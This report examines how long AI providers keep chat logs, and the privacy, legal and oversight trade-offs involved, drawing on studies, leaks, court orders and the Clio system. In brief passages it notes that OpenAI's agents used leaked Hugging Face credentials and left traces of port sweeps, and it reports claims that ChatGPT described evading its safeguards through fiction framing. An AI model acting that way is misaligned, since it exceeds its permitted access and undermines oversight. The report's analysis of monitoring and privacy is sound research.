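Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, calls chatbots "the world's most trusted strangers", because people confide in them even though chatbots have no duty of secrecy like a doctor's. The best counts of what people confide come from users who gave researchers their whole ChatGPT history. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used an AI model to label 1.24 million messages from histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. A quarter of the messages with personal information concerned work or education, and about 8,000 contained account credentials.

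*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 22 per cent of conversation turns, in 35 per cent of conversations, and in more than half of conversations about mental health. The count is generous, because the researchers told the model that did the counting to assume that whatever users asked about was about them. It counted one message that mentioned only the ad blocking someone did in Firefox.

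*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found health information in 21 per cent of the 179,057 donated conversations it analysed. Two-thirds of these contained only low-risk details, such as a diet plan or an age given for context. But 3.6 per cent of all the conversations analysed posed a high risk, for example because they named a hospital or revealed a stigmatised condition. The median user had 75 conversations, so if the high-risk ones were spread evenly, that user would have two or three.

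These rates may not hold for other users, because the donors were mostly young and comfortable with technology, and some may have asked ChatGPT about symptoms because they had trouble seeing a doctor. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) summarises earlier research that found email addresses, health conditions and passport numbers in public collections of chats. The donor study adds an estimate of how often people reveal such things.

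A single conversation can reveal a lot about a person. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) counted how many of 21 personal attributes a model could correctly infer from one mental health conversation. The model averaged about 7 on its first guess and 8.5 if any of three guesses counted. In the worst case, it got 11 right on the first guess and 15 within three.

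### What a model can infer from the rest

Removing these disclosures from a transcript does not make its author anonymous. Zaman and Garimella removed names and dropped messages in which users openly described themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two". They then had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, guess the traits of 1,057 users from what remained.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Model, first 5% of messages | Model, full history |
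|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 43% | 52% |

The model did much better than simple guessing on country, but only somewhat better on gender and age. Country was probably easiest because the text still contained clues such as currencies, local slang and, for Brazilians, Portuguese. For gender, the model relied heavily on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It classed nearly half of the women as men. It didn't correctly identify any user over 45. Wrong guesses can also harm people, for instance if a company uses them to decide who sees a job advert.

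Shorter retention would reduce disclosure more than inference. The disclosures were spread almost evenly through people's histories, so deleting half of a history would remove about half of them. But the model achieved most of its gain in predicting gender with only a twentieth of the messages. Facts from a deleted chat may also remain elsewhere. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved to its "memory" of users, and found that users had not asked for 95 per cent of them to be saved.

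Zaman and Garimella compared how well personal traits could be guessed from the chats of 212 of the Indian users and from the same people's Google and YouTube histories. They scored the guesses using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Chats were best for guessing education (0.78) and vote in the last general election (0.52). Google searches were better than chats for income (0.62 against 0.56), and YouTube searches were better than chats for religion (0.83 against 0.71). A stored chat history therefore seems about as revealing as a search history, although the two reveal somewhat different things.

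A model can sometimes go further and name the author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used partly redacted transcripts of scientists telling an AI interviewer about their work. They gave an AI agent a profile drawn from each transcript and let it search the web. By the researchers' own judgement, it correctly named 9 of 33 scientists and wrongly named 2. In another test, it identified 67 per cent of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with 90 per cent of its answers correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

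Both groups were easy targets because the scientists had published papers on the projects they described, and the Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash leaves fewer public traces. Even so, the result weakens an argument critics made in the dispute over credit card records, that an attacker would struggle to find the outside information needed to put a name to a record. An agent that can search the web finds much of that information by itself.

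### Text and metadata from the same users

No study seems to measure how much more text reveals about AI users than metadata does about the same users. Zaman and Garimella's comparison doesn't measure this, because the search queries it uses are also content.

Some services use a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. Many of these services log the choice even when content logging is off. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) used real requests from public chat collections and found that 20 logged choices could separate people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, with an AUC of 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5). Chen calls this result exploratory because the AI labels for medical requests failed an accuracy check.

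Chen used the text to decide who counted as a frequent medical asker, so the study can't show how much more a snooper would learn by reading the messages. A direct comparison would be fairly easy because donated ChatGPT histories include the time of each message. Researchers could hide the words, keep the times and lengths, and have the same model guess the same traits.

### Other people's data in agent logs

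The studies of donated chats counted only what users typed. An agent's transcript also contains whatever its tools return, and much of that can belong to people who have never used the product. In the booking session, a search for "oncology referral" might also bring up an email in which the woman's sister describes her own diagnosis. The sister wrote to one person, but her email would be in the log of the company behind the assistant and perhaps in the model provider's too. She can't opt out, and she wouldn't know whom to ask to delete it.

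The sister's details are also harder to filter out. The software can search for the account holder's name, but it has no list of everyone who has written to that person. A general filter for names would catch some of them, but the sister could still be recognisable from her job, town and illness.

Nobody appears to have counted how much of this material agent logs contain. The nearest evidence is about people pasting other people's data into chatbots. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a student who, while sorting customer complaints, had not realised that an address or date of birth "would be that important". The student had a chance to consider what to share, but an agent with access to a mailbox can open fifty messages without anyone deciding whether each one should be logged.

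A thief who finds a working key in a transcript can use it to take more data, as OpenAI's agents did with leaked Hugging Face credentials. The owner can prevent further use by cancelling the key, but a patient has no similar remedy when a diagnosis leaks. Keys often have recognisable formats, so a company can replace most of them with hashes without losing much that an overseer needs. Emails and medical letters are much harder to remove because the overseer may need to read them to judge what the agent did.

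### Leaks

Large numbers of stored chats have already leaked. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat text and secret keys. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had accessed about 300 million messages from 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. Some users had asked about suicide. According to DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people*, leaks from AI services have exposed full names, addresses and ID numbers together with chat histories.

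Search engines have also exposed chats that users shared through links. In summer 2025, Google indexed shared ChatGPT conversations, and 404 Media reported that a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of them. Weeks later, *Forbes* found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many of the users probably thought that only people with the link could see the page. These cases are weak evidence against keeping logs, because the users had created the shared pages themselves and the same thing could have happened at a company that deleted its own logs after a day.

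In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's developer platform. It could help a criminal write convincing scam emails to these customers, but because it contained no chats, it didn't reveal what any of them had asked a model.

Text can also reach strangers without a leak. Contractors hired to rate conversations with Meta's AI told *Business Insider* in August 2025 that they often saw users' names, phone numbers and photographs. The users may not have expected anyone to read their chats.

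The damage from a leak depends on how much text the company has kept. With steady use, a company that keeps chats for two years holds about 24 times as much text as one that keeps them for 30 days. If a million leaked conversations resembled those in Zaman and Hoque's sample, about 36,000 would contain high-risk health information.

### Whether people hold back

People who know that someone may read their words might stop asking about lawful things. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when the press revealed the NSA's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the revelations and measured the gap between them. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*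 (2017) reports that views fell immediately by over 30 per cent. A similar study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a fall of about 5 per cent.

The Signpost points out that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one. The Boston Marathon bombing may be a bigger problem, because it probably drew readers to these articles in April 2013, and traffic would then have fallen by the summer anyway.

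A randomised experiment can avoid this kind of coincidence. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a news article on a sensitive subject, and the researchers randomised whether the article mentioned the collection of personal data. When it did, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13 per cent, and their odds of feeling comfortable disclosing something about themselves by 23 per cent.

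These effects are small, and surveillance may not explain all of them. The surveillance articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and they differed from the control articles in other ways. In one pair, the control article was about a ban on abortion, and the surveillance article was about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used against them. People might be less willing to give an opinion on the second story for reasons that have little to do with their own privacy. Participants who happened to see more surveillance articles were not consistently less comfortable than those who saw fewer, so the effect may not last.

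Saha (2025) argues in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* that chatbot users would hold back if they felt watched. His evidence comes from social media, where people who knew researchers were monitoring them changed their behaviour, some by posting less often and expressing fewer emotions. No experiment seems to have tested whether chatbot users react the same way.

In a DuckDuckGo survey, a third of chatbot users said they told chatbots things that they kept from other people. CyberInsider reports that the company questioned 1,944 American adults in June 2026, and that 43 per cent of parents with children at home had told an AI something they had never shared with a doctor or anyone close to them, compared with 25 per cent of users without children at home. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and runs its own chatbot service, so it has an interest in the subject.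 It also says that people know little about what AI companies do with their chats. If that is why they are so open, they may become more guarded as they learn about logging. A provider could test this by telling a random group of users that staff may read flagged chats, then comparing how often that group and other users ask about health or the law.

If people do become more guarded, monitoring will also become less effective. Someone who stops telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts loses a possible source of help, and monitoring can no longer detect those thoughts.

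### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the system had marked the chats as possible warnings of real-world violence. Staff reviewed the account, banned it, and considered telling the police. They decided against it because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", as OpenAI's vice-president O'Leary (2026) later wrote to Canada's AI minister. The attacker killed eight people, six of them at a school, more than seven months after the ban, according to Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

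The public doesn't know exactly what the reviewers read. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a lawsuit describes a spring 2025 conversation, before the ban, in which the attacker told ChatGPT about violent thoughts. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covers a *Mother Jones* article that doesn't describe its sources. According to that article, ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations about chats in the months before the attack. Chats after June 2025 can't have influenced the reviewers' decision, and some may have come from the attacker's second account.

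OpenAI's system for catching banned users who came back missed that account, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve the system and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company apologised in April, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web, 2026).

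The case is good evidence that text can provide a warning that metadata can't. The attacker could have passed for a novelist based on metadata alone. Metadata would have been more useful for linking the second account to the first.

The case is weaker evidence for storing everyone's transcripts. OpenAI's software flagged the chats months before the attack, and its staff read them but chose not to pass on the warning. Keeping the text of flagged accounts could have given them a second chance to do so. OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for passing on warnings several months before O'Leary's letter, but apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned.

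Looser criteria would also expose more harmless people to the police. Suppose a provider has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack.

| | Strict criteria | Loose criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Share of harmless users reported | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Harmless users reported | About 500 | About 10,000 |

In this invented example, the provider reports 20 more attackers and about 9,500 more harmless people, or 475 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept 475 reports of harmless people to prevent a massacre if each report only meant that a trained officer read a page of text. They might not if each one sent armed police to someone's home, including the homes of people in a mental health crisis who had turned to a chatbot for help.

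OpenAI's letter doesn't include the real figures outsiders would need to replace these invented ones. Geist (2026), writing soon after the attack, argued that regulation should start with transparency. He wants AI companies to publish their standards for reporting users and an annual total of their disclosures to governments and police. If the standards prove too strict, he thinks governments should help write uniform ones. The annual totals would show how many people companies report, but to judge the standards, outsiders would also need the police to publish how many of those people had posed a real threat.

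## How long AI logs must or may be kept

A company can leak, search or hand over only the text it still has. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping logs, European privacy law limits how long they can be kept without giving a number, and a court can order a company to stop deleting them altogether. The provider chooses how long to keep logs within those bounds.

### Laws that require logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general assistant that reads email is not normally high-risk, so the Act would not require the company behind the booking session to log anything. The requirement could well apply to an employer who used the same assistant to rank applicants.

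The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record "events" automatically throughout its life. These events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

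None of these provisions mentions prompts, answers or transcripts. A hiring tool could record that it scored application 4117 at 10:32, which version of the model it used, and that a recruiter overruled the score, without copying a word of the CV. The Act doesn't settle whether some risks, such as discrimination, can be identified without the CV, so a regulator might still argue that they can't.

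It is more specific about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A police force would have to keep the image of a matched face, but the list does not require it to keep images of everyone else who walked past.

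Both provisions also let other laws, "in particular" those on personal data, override the six-month period. Nobody has to comply yet. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies it directly supervises to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, which could include transcripts.

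Technical standards will probably determine what counts as an "event" in practice. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging. Under the draft, systems log during routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Entries contain error codes, severity, retries, times and component names, with user identifiers "where privacy permits". Companies would store logs long term only where law or regulation requires it. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European counterpart was still out for comment.

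*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that event logs of this kind are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system about who is responsible for what. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that companies need full transcripts. If a recruiter approves 200 rankings in ten minutes, the timestamps alone show that she wasn't checking them. A transcript would matter more if the system had misled her about what she was approving.

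### China, India and the United States

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that find a user breaking the law to keep records and report the user. They also forbid providers from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that identify someone. A 2025 rule lets users ask for AI-generated material without a visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for six months. These rules are more about recording who did something than about keeping everyone's text.

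India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies since 2022 to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days. The data protection rules that the government published in November 2025 cover much more. They require companies to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, so that the state can request them for purposes such as national security. Chats contain a lot of personal data, so an AI company could easily read this as a duty to keep the text of chats. Under the timetable published with the rules, the requirement starts in May 2027.

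American law requires a provider that reports child sexual abuse material to preserve the contents of the report, and related files that give context, for a year. In 2024 Congress extended the period from 90 days. The duty applies only after the provider has found something to report.

| Rule | Minimum period | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Six months | Events, plus matched inputs for remote biometric identification |
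| China, Cybersecurity Law | Six months | Network logs |
| India, CERT-In directions | 180 days | System logs |
| India, data protection rules | One year | Personal data, traffic data and logs |
| US, child-abuse reports | One year | Contents of the report and related files |

India's data protection rules are the only ones in the table that could require a company to store ordinary users' chats in bulk.

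### What the GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no maximum retention period. Its data minimisation rule limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule lets the company keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The AI Act leaves both rules in force. A company that stores transcripts for safety must therefore be able to explain which harms it is looking for and why it needs to keep the transcripts for that long to find them.

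The EU's Court of Justice applied storage limitation in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault and then forgotten to delete the copy. An ethical hacker got into the database about a year and a half later. The court ruled that the company could not keep the copy for longer than it needed for testing and repairs, even though the company held the original data lawfully. By the same reasoning, a company that copies chats for monitoring would need a separate justification for keeping the copy once the monitoring is complete.

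People can also ask a company to delete their data. The company may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim, but the GDPR has no general exception for safety. If the company relies on "legitimate interests" to keep the data, a user can object, and the company must then show compelling reasons to continue. It could probably do this for a user it suspects of building malware, but it would struggle to in the case of the woman in the booking session, especially because her letter contains health data, which legitimate interests alone don't justify keeping.

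Regulators have given more guidance on security logs than on chats. In 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended keeping security logs for six months to a year, and accepted up to three years where a company can show a particular need. But these logs record who opened or changed a piece of data and when, so the recommendation is not a precedent for keeping the data itself. No European regulator seems to have set a retention period for transcripts kept for safety.

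The most defensible approach under current law is probably to keep event records for six months to a year, delete most text much sooner, and keep flagged text until someone has dealt with it. The law may become looser. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

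### The order to stop deleting

A lawsuit can force a company to keep logs it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans, its Team plan, and ordinary use of the API, the interface that connects developers' software to the model. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had not stored.

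The duty ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains the publishers had named, wherever those accounts were.

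OpenAI stored the preserved text separately, let only a small legal and security team open it, and barred any use other than meeting legal obligations, so nobody could search it for misuse as part of oversight. Users who had deleted their chats still lost the privacy that deletion would have given them.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later settled for 20 million. The parties still disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over all 20 million. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations bore specifically on their work. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample.

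OpenAI proposed to find those conversations by searching for keywords and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles. For the rest, it offered the output of classifiers, which could show how people use ChatGPT without showing what they wrote. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. She reasoned that the other conversations were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair-use defence relies partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

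District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that the users had "voluntarily submitted" their chats, unlike people whose calls the government had wiretapped, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about location data in *Chatrie* that June, but that case was about police searches and doesn't control what the parties to a lawsuit can demand from each other.

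OpenAI then complied, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In a separate case, Anthropic had agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations.

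According to the filing, OpenAI compresses old conversations for long-term storage and can then search them only by a little metadata, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions a particular newspaper or poison, it would have to decompress billions of them. So a company that keeps text for years may not be able to search it when a new suspicion arises.

### Why removing names is not enough

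A company can remove names from a customer database by deleting a column, but identifying details in a chat can appear anywhere in the text. Suppose the woman in the booking session had written, "Dr Okafor wants a biopsy. I'm the only Welsh-speaking vet in Leeds, so please keep this off the practice calendar." A program can easily remove "Okafor". To protect the woman, it would also have to detect that her occupation, language and city together identify her, though each is harmless by itself.

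In 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names. Reporters at the *Times* identified one of the users from her searches. Experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that an AI agent with web access could now do much of that work.

A small error rate can also leave personal data in many conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found personal data in 35 per cent of conversations, on a generous count. If the same were true of the 20 million, and a program cleaned 99 per cent of the affected conversations perfectly, about 70,000 would still contain personal data.

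Removing every identity would still leave private text. OpenAI told the court that its process was not designed to remove medical details, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code that did not directly identify anyone. Its more reassuring public account describes a process "intended to remove or mask PII and other private information" (PII is personally identifiable information). OpenAI had an interest in stressing the risk to the court and playing it down to its users, but the risk is real, since a company's source code can be secret even if it doesn't name the programmer.

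Removing everything private would largely defeat the purpose of keeping the text, since an overseer often needs those details to judge what an agent did.

How much this matters depends on who gets the text. In this lawsuit, the readers are lawyers and experts who work under a court's protective order, with controls on copying, and have little reason to identify anyone. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, said OpenAI's resistance made sense as public relations but not as law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. De-identified chats would be far more dangerous if a thief got them, or someone who already knew the vet.

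### What providers promise

The table gives the ordinary terms that four companies published in 2025. Providers revise these often, so anyone who needs the figures in force in December 2026 should check the current policies. Some of the most capable models have special terms that override the ordinary ones.

| Provider | Consumer text | Business text | Flagged or reviewed text | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
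| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | API: 30 days. Enterprise: the customer decides, then up to 30 days after deletion | Longer if law or security requires; no fixed period | No period stated |
| Anthropic | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | API: 30 days | Up to two years | Up to seven years |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with activity saving off | Gemini API: 55 days | Up to three years for chats that people review | No period stated |
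| DeepSeek | As long as needed; no fixed period | No fixed period | As long as needed to handle a violation | No period stated |

OpenAI's 30-day period for consumer chats starts when the user deletes the chat, so someone who has used ChatGPT for three years and never deleted anything has three years of text on its servers. For the API, the period starts when the request is made.

The longest period for text in the table is five years, which Anthropic applies to people who let it train models on their chats, and it is unrelated to oversight. Anthropic allows itself to keep text that it flags as a possible violation of its rules for two years, and the scores that its safety classifiers assign for seven years. It is the only one of the four companies that published a separate period for scores, so customers of the other three can't tell how long a label such as "possible self-harm" will stay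 attached to them.

### How much text each period leaves exposed

If use is steady, the amount of text a company holds is simple to work out:

text held = text received per day × days kept

A company that keeps everything for five years therefore holds about 61 times as much text as one that deletes it after 30 days. If use is growing, the ratio is smaller because most of the text is recent. The last column of this table assumes that the amount of text the company receives doubles each year.

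| Period | Text held compared with 30 days, steady use | The same, if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.1 times | 0.1 times |
| 55 days | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 6 times | 5 times |
| 18 months | 18 times | 12 times |
| Two years | 24 times | 14 times |
| Five years | 61 times | 17 times |

The last column shows the company's total. A person who has chatted at the same rate for five years still has 61 times as much exposure.

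A company that keeps only flagged text for longer holds much less than one that keeps everything. Suppose it deletes most chats after 30 days but keeps for two years the 0.1 per cent that its monitor flags. With steady use, the flagged chats add only about 2 per cent to the text it holds. Flagging 1 per cent would add about 23 per cent, and keeping everything for two years would add more than 2,000 per cent. However, after 30 days the company can't go back to a chat that its monitor missed.

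### Whether any period has evidence behind it

The best reason to keep an unflagged chat is that someone may later discover that it involved misuse. The right retention period depends on how long such discoveries take and how often the old text makes a difference. No AI company appears to have published either figure.

A few known cases give a rough idea of how long logs need to be kept. Criminals used a stolen AI key for about three weeks, and OpenAI took about as long to stop the July 2026 campaign to extract its models' reasoning. Thirty days of text would have covered most or all of both. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents. Thirty days of records would have reached back past the first port sweep, but not to the message boards that agents had used in May. The Tumbler Ridge attack came more than seven months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account, so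 a six-month log would have been too short. But OpenAI had flagged that account, so a rule to keep flagged text longer would have preserved its chats.

Short retention periods probably look better than they are. When misuse is suspected only after the logs have been deleted, investigators may never be able to establish that it happened, so it doesn't appear on any list of known cases.

Ordinary computer security has better data on how long intrusions go unnoticed. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days, or 26 days when an outsider alerted the victim. Some go unnoticed far longer. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, hackers began sending out infected software updates in spring 2020, and nobody noticed until December. The White House responded by telling federal agencies to keep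 most logs readily searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. The State Department detected the intrusion because it had paid for a fuller log, which showed when someone opened a message. Microsoft couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs. It later doubled the standard retention period for customers' audit logs to 180 days.

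This is good evidence for keeping event logs for longer than a month, but poor evidence for keeping text, because the record that exposed the hackers contained no emails. It also doesn't support six months in particular, which is the minimum in the EU and China, and effectively in India. None of those rules includes a reason for the number, which looks more like a convention than a conclusion drawn from evidence.

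A provider could produce the missing evidence from its own investigations by recording, for each confirmed case, the age of the oldest text that changed its decision and whether metadata or flagged chats alone would have led to the same decision. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 70 needed nothing older than 30 days, 20 needed text up to six months old, and 10 needed text up to five years old. Extending the period from 30 days to six months would help in 20 more cases and multiply the stored text by 6. Extending it to five years would help in another 10 cases and multiply the stored text by another 10. A company that wants to keep everyone's chats for years should be able to replace these invented numbers with real ones.

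## Keeping scores and summaries instead of text

A company can keep a derived record of a transcript, such as a score or a short summary, for years after deleting the text. This exposes much less about the user than keeping the transcript would.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study millions of conversations without having people read them.

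| Step | What Clio does | What would remain of the booking session |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details | "Find a letter and book a medical appointment" |
| Group | Clio converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and puts similar answers together | One of several hundred requests to book appointments |
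| Drop | Clio removes groups with too few conversations or accounts | The same group, which is large enough to stay |
| Describe | A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details | "Help users schedule healthcare visits" |
| Audit | A model rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2 | The same description, rated 5 |

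Analysts see the descriptions, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, and the number of conversations in each group. Clio still has to read the raw text first, so Anthropic must keep each conversation at least until Clio has run. A run cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, so money is not much of an obstacle to having Clio read every conversation.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy was lower, at 84 per cent, on artificial chats about harmful topics, probably in part because Claude was evasive about such material.

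In a privacy test, an AI auditor checked 5,000 real conversations and found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10 per cent of them. After the extraction step, this fell to about 1.5 per cent, and the auditor found no such information in the final descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 test examples, the auditor was right 98 per cent of the time.

### What the auditor missed

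These results provide little evidence of how well Clio protects a secret that someone is trying to extract. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They added artificial medical chats to 1,000 real ones from a public collection, and tested whether an outsider could learn a person's illness from the group descriptions. The outsider knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the system.

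When Clio ran on Claude models, the outsider learned the illness in 17 per cent of cases, with no wrong answers. On Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not written Clio's instructions, the outsider learned it in 65 per cent. The attack succeeded less often on larger collections. With 100,000 chats, it succeeded in 2 per cent of cases on Claude, even though the outsider now knew five symptoms.

The auditor caught none of these leaks. In one test, 163 group descriptions revealed an illness, and the auditor gave more than half of them its top privacy rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or locations, and that age, gender and illness were general information. But a colleague or relative might recognise someone from those details alone.

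Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and given its aggregate results to three outside research groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. Anthropic considers planting chats impractical because it samples from a very large volume of traffic and publishes the sampling dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The attack is probably a small risk to any one user, but it is good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on an AI auditor to catch leaks.

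### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio can find abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Clio grouped their requests. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together, and banned them. Clio also led staff to a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meaning, it can group requests whose wording differs too much for a text search to match.

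Anthropic switches off much of Clio's privacy protection when it runs the tool for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these runs do not drop small groups or audit the descriptions, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Designated staff can then open the flagged conversations. The reassuring privacy results for Clio as a research tool therefore do not apply when it is used for oversight.

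Clio is also poor at finding rare harm, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke its election rules. That is about five conversations, probably too few to form a group.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protection depends on how well AI models follow instructions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't. It limits how much any one conversation can change what a system publishes:

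Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the method, x and x′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, E is any set of possible results, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding the woman's booking session can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 2.7 times if ε is 1, and about 148 times if ε is 5.

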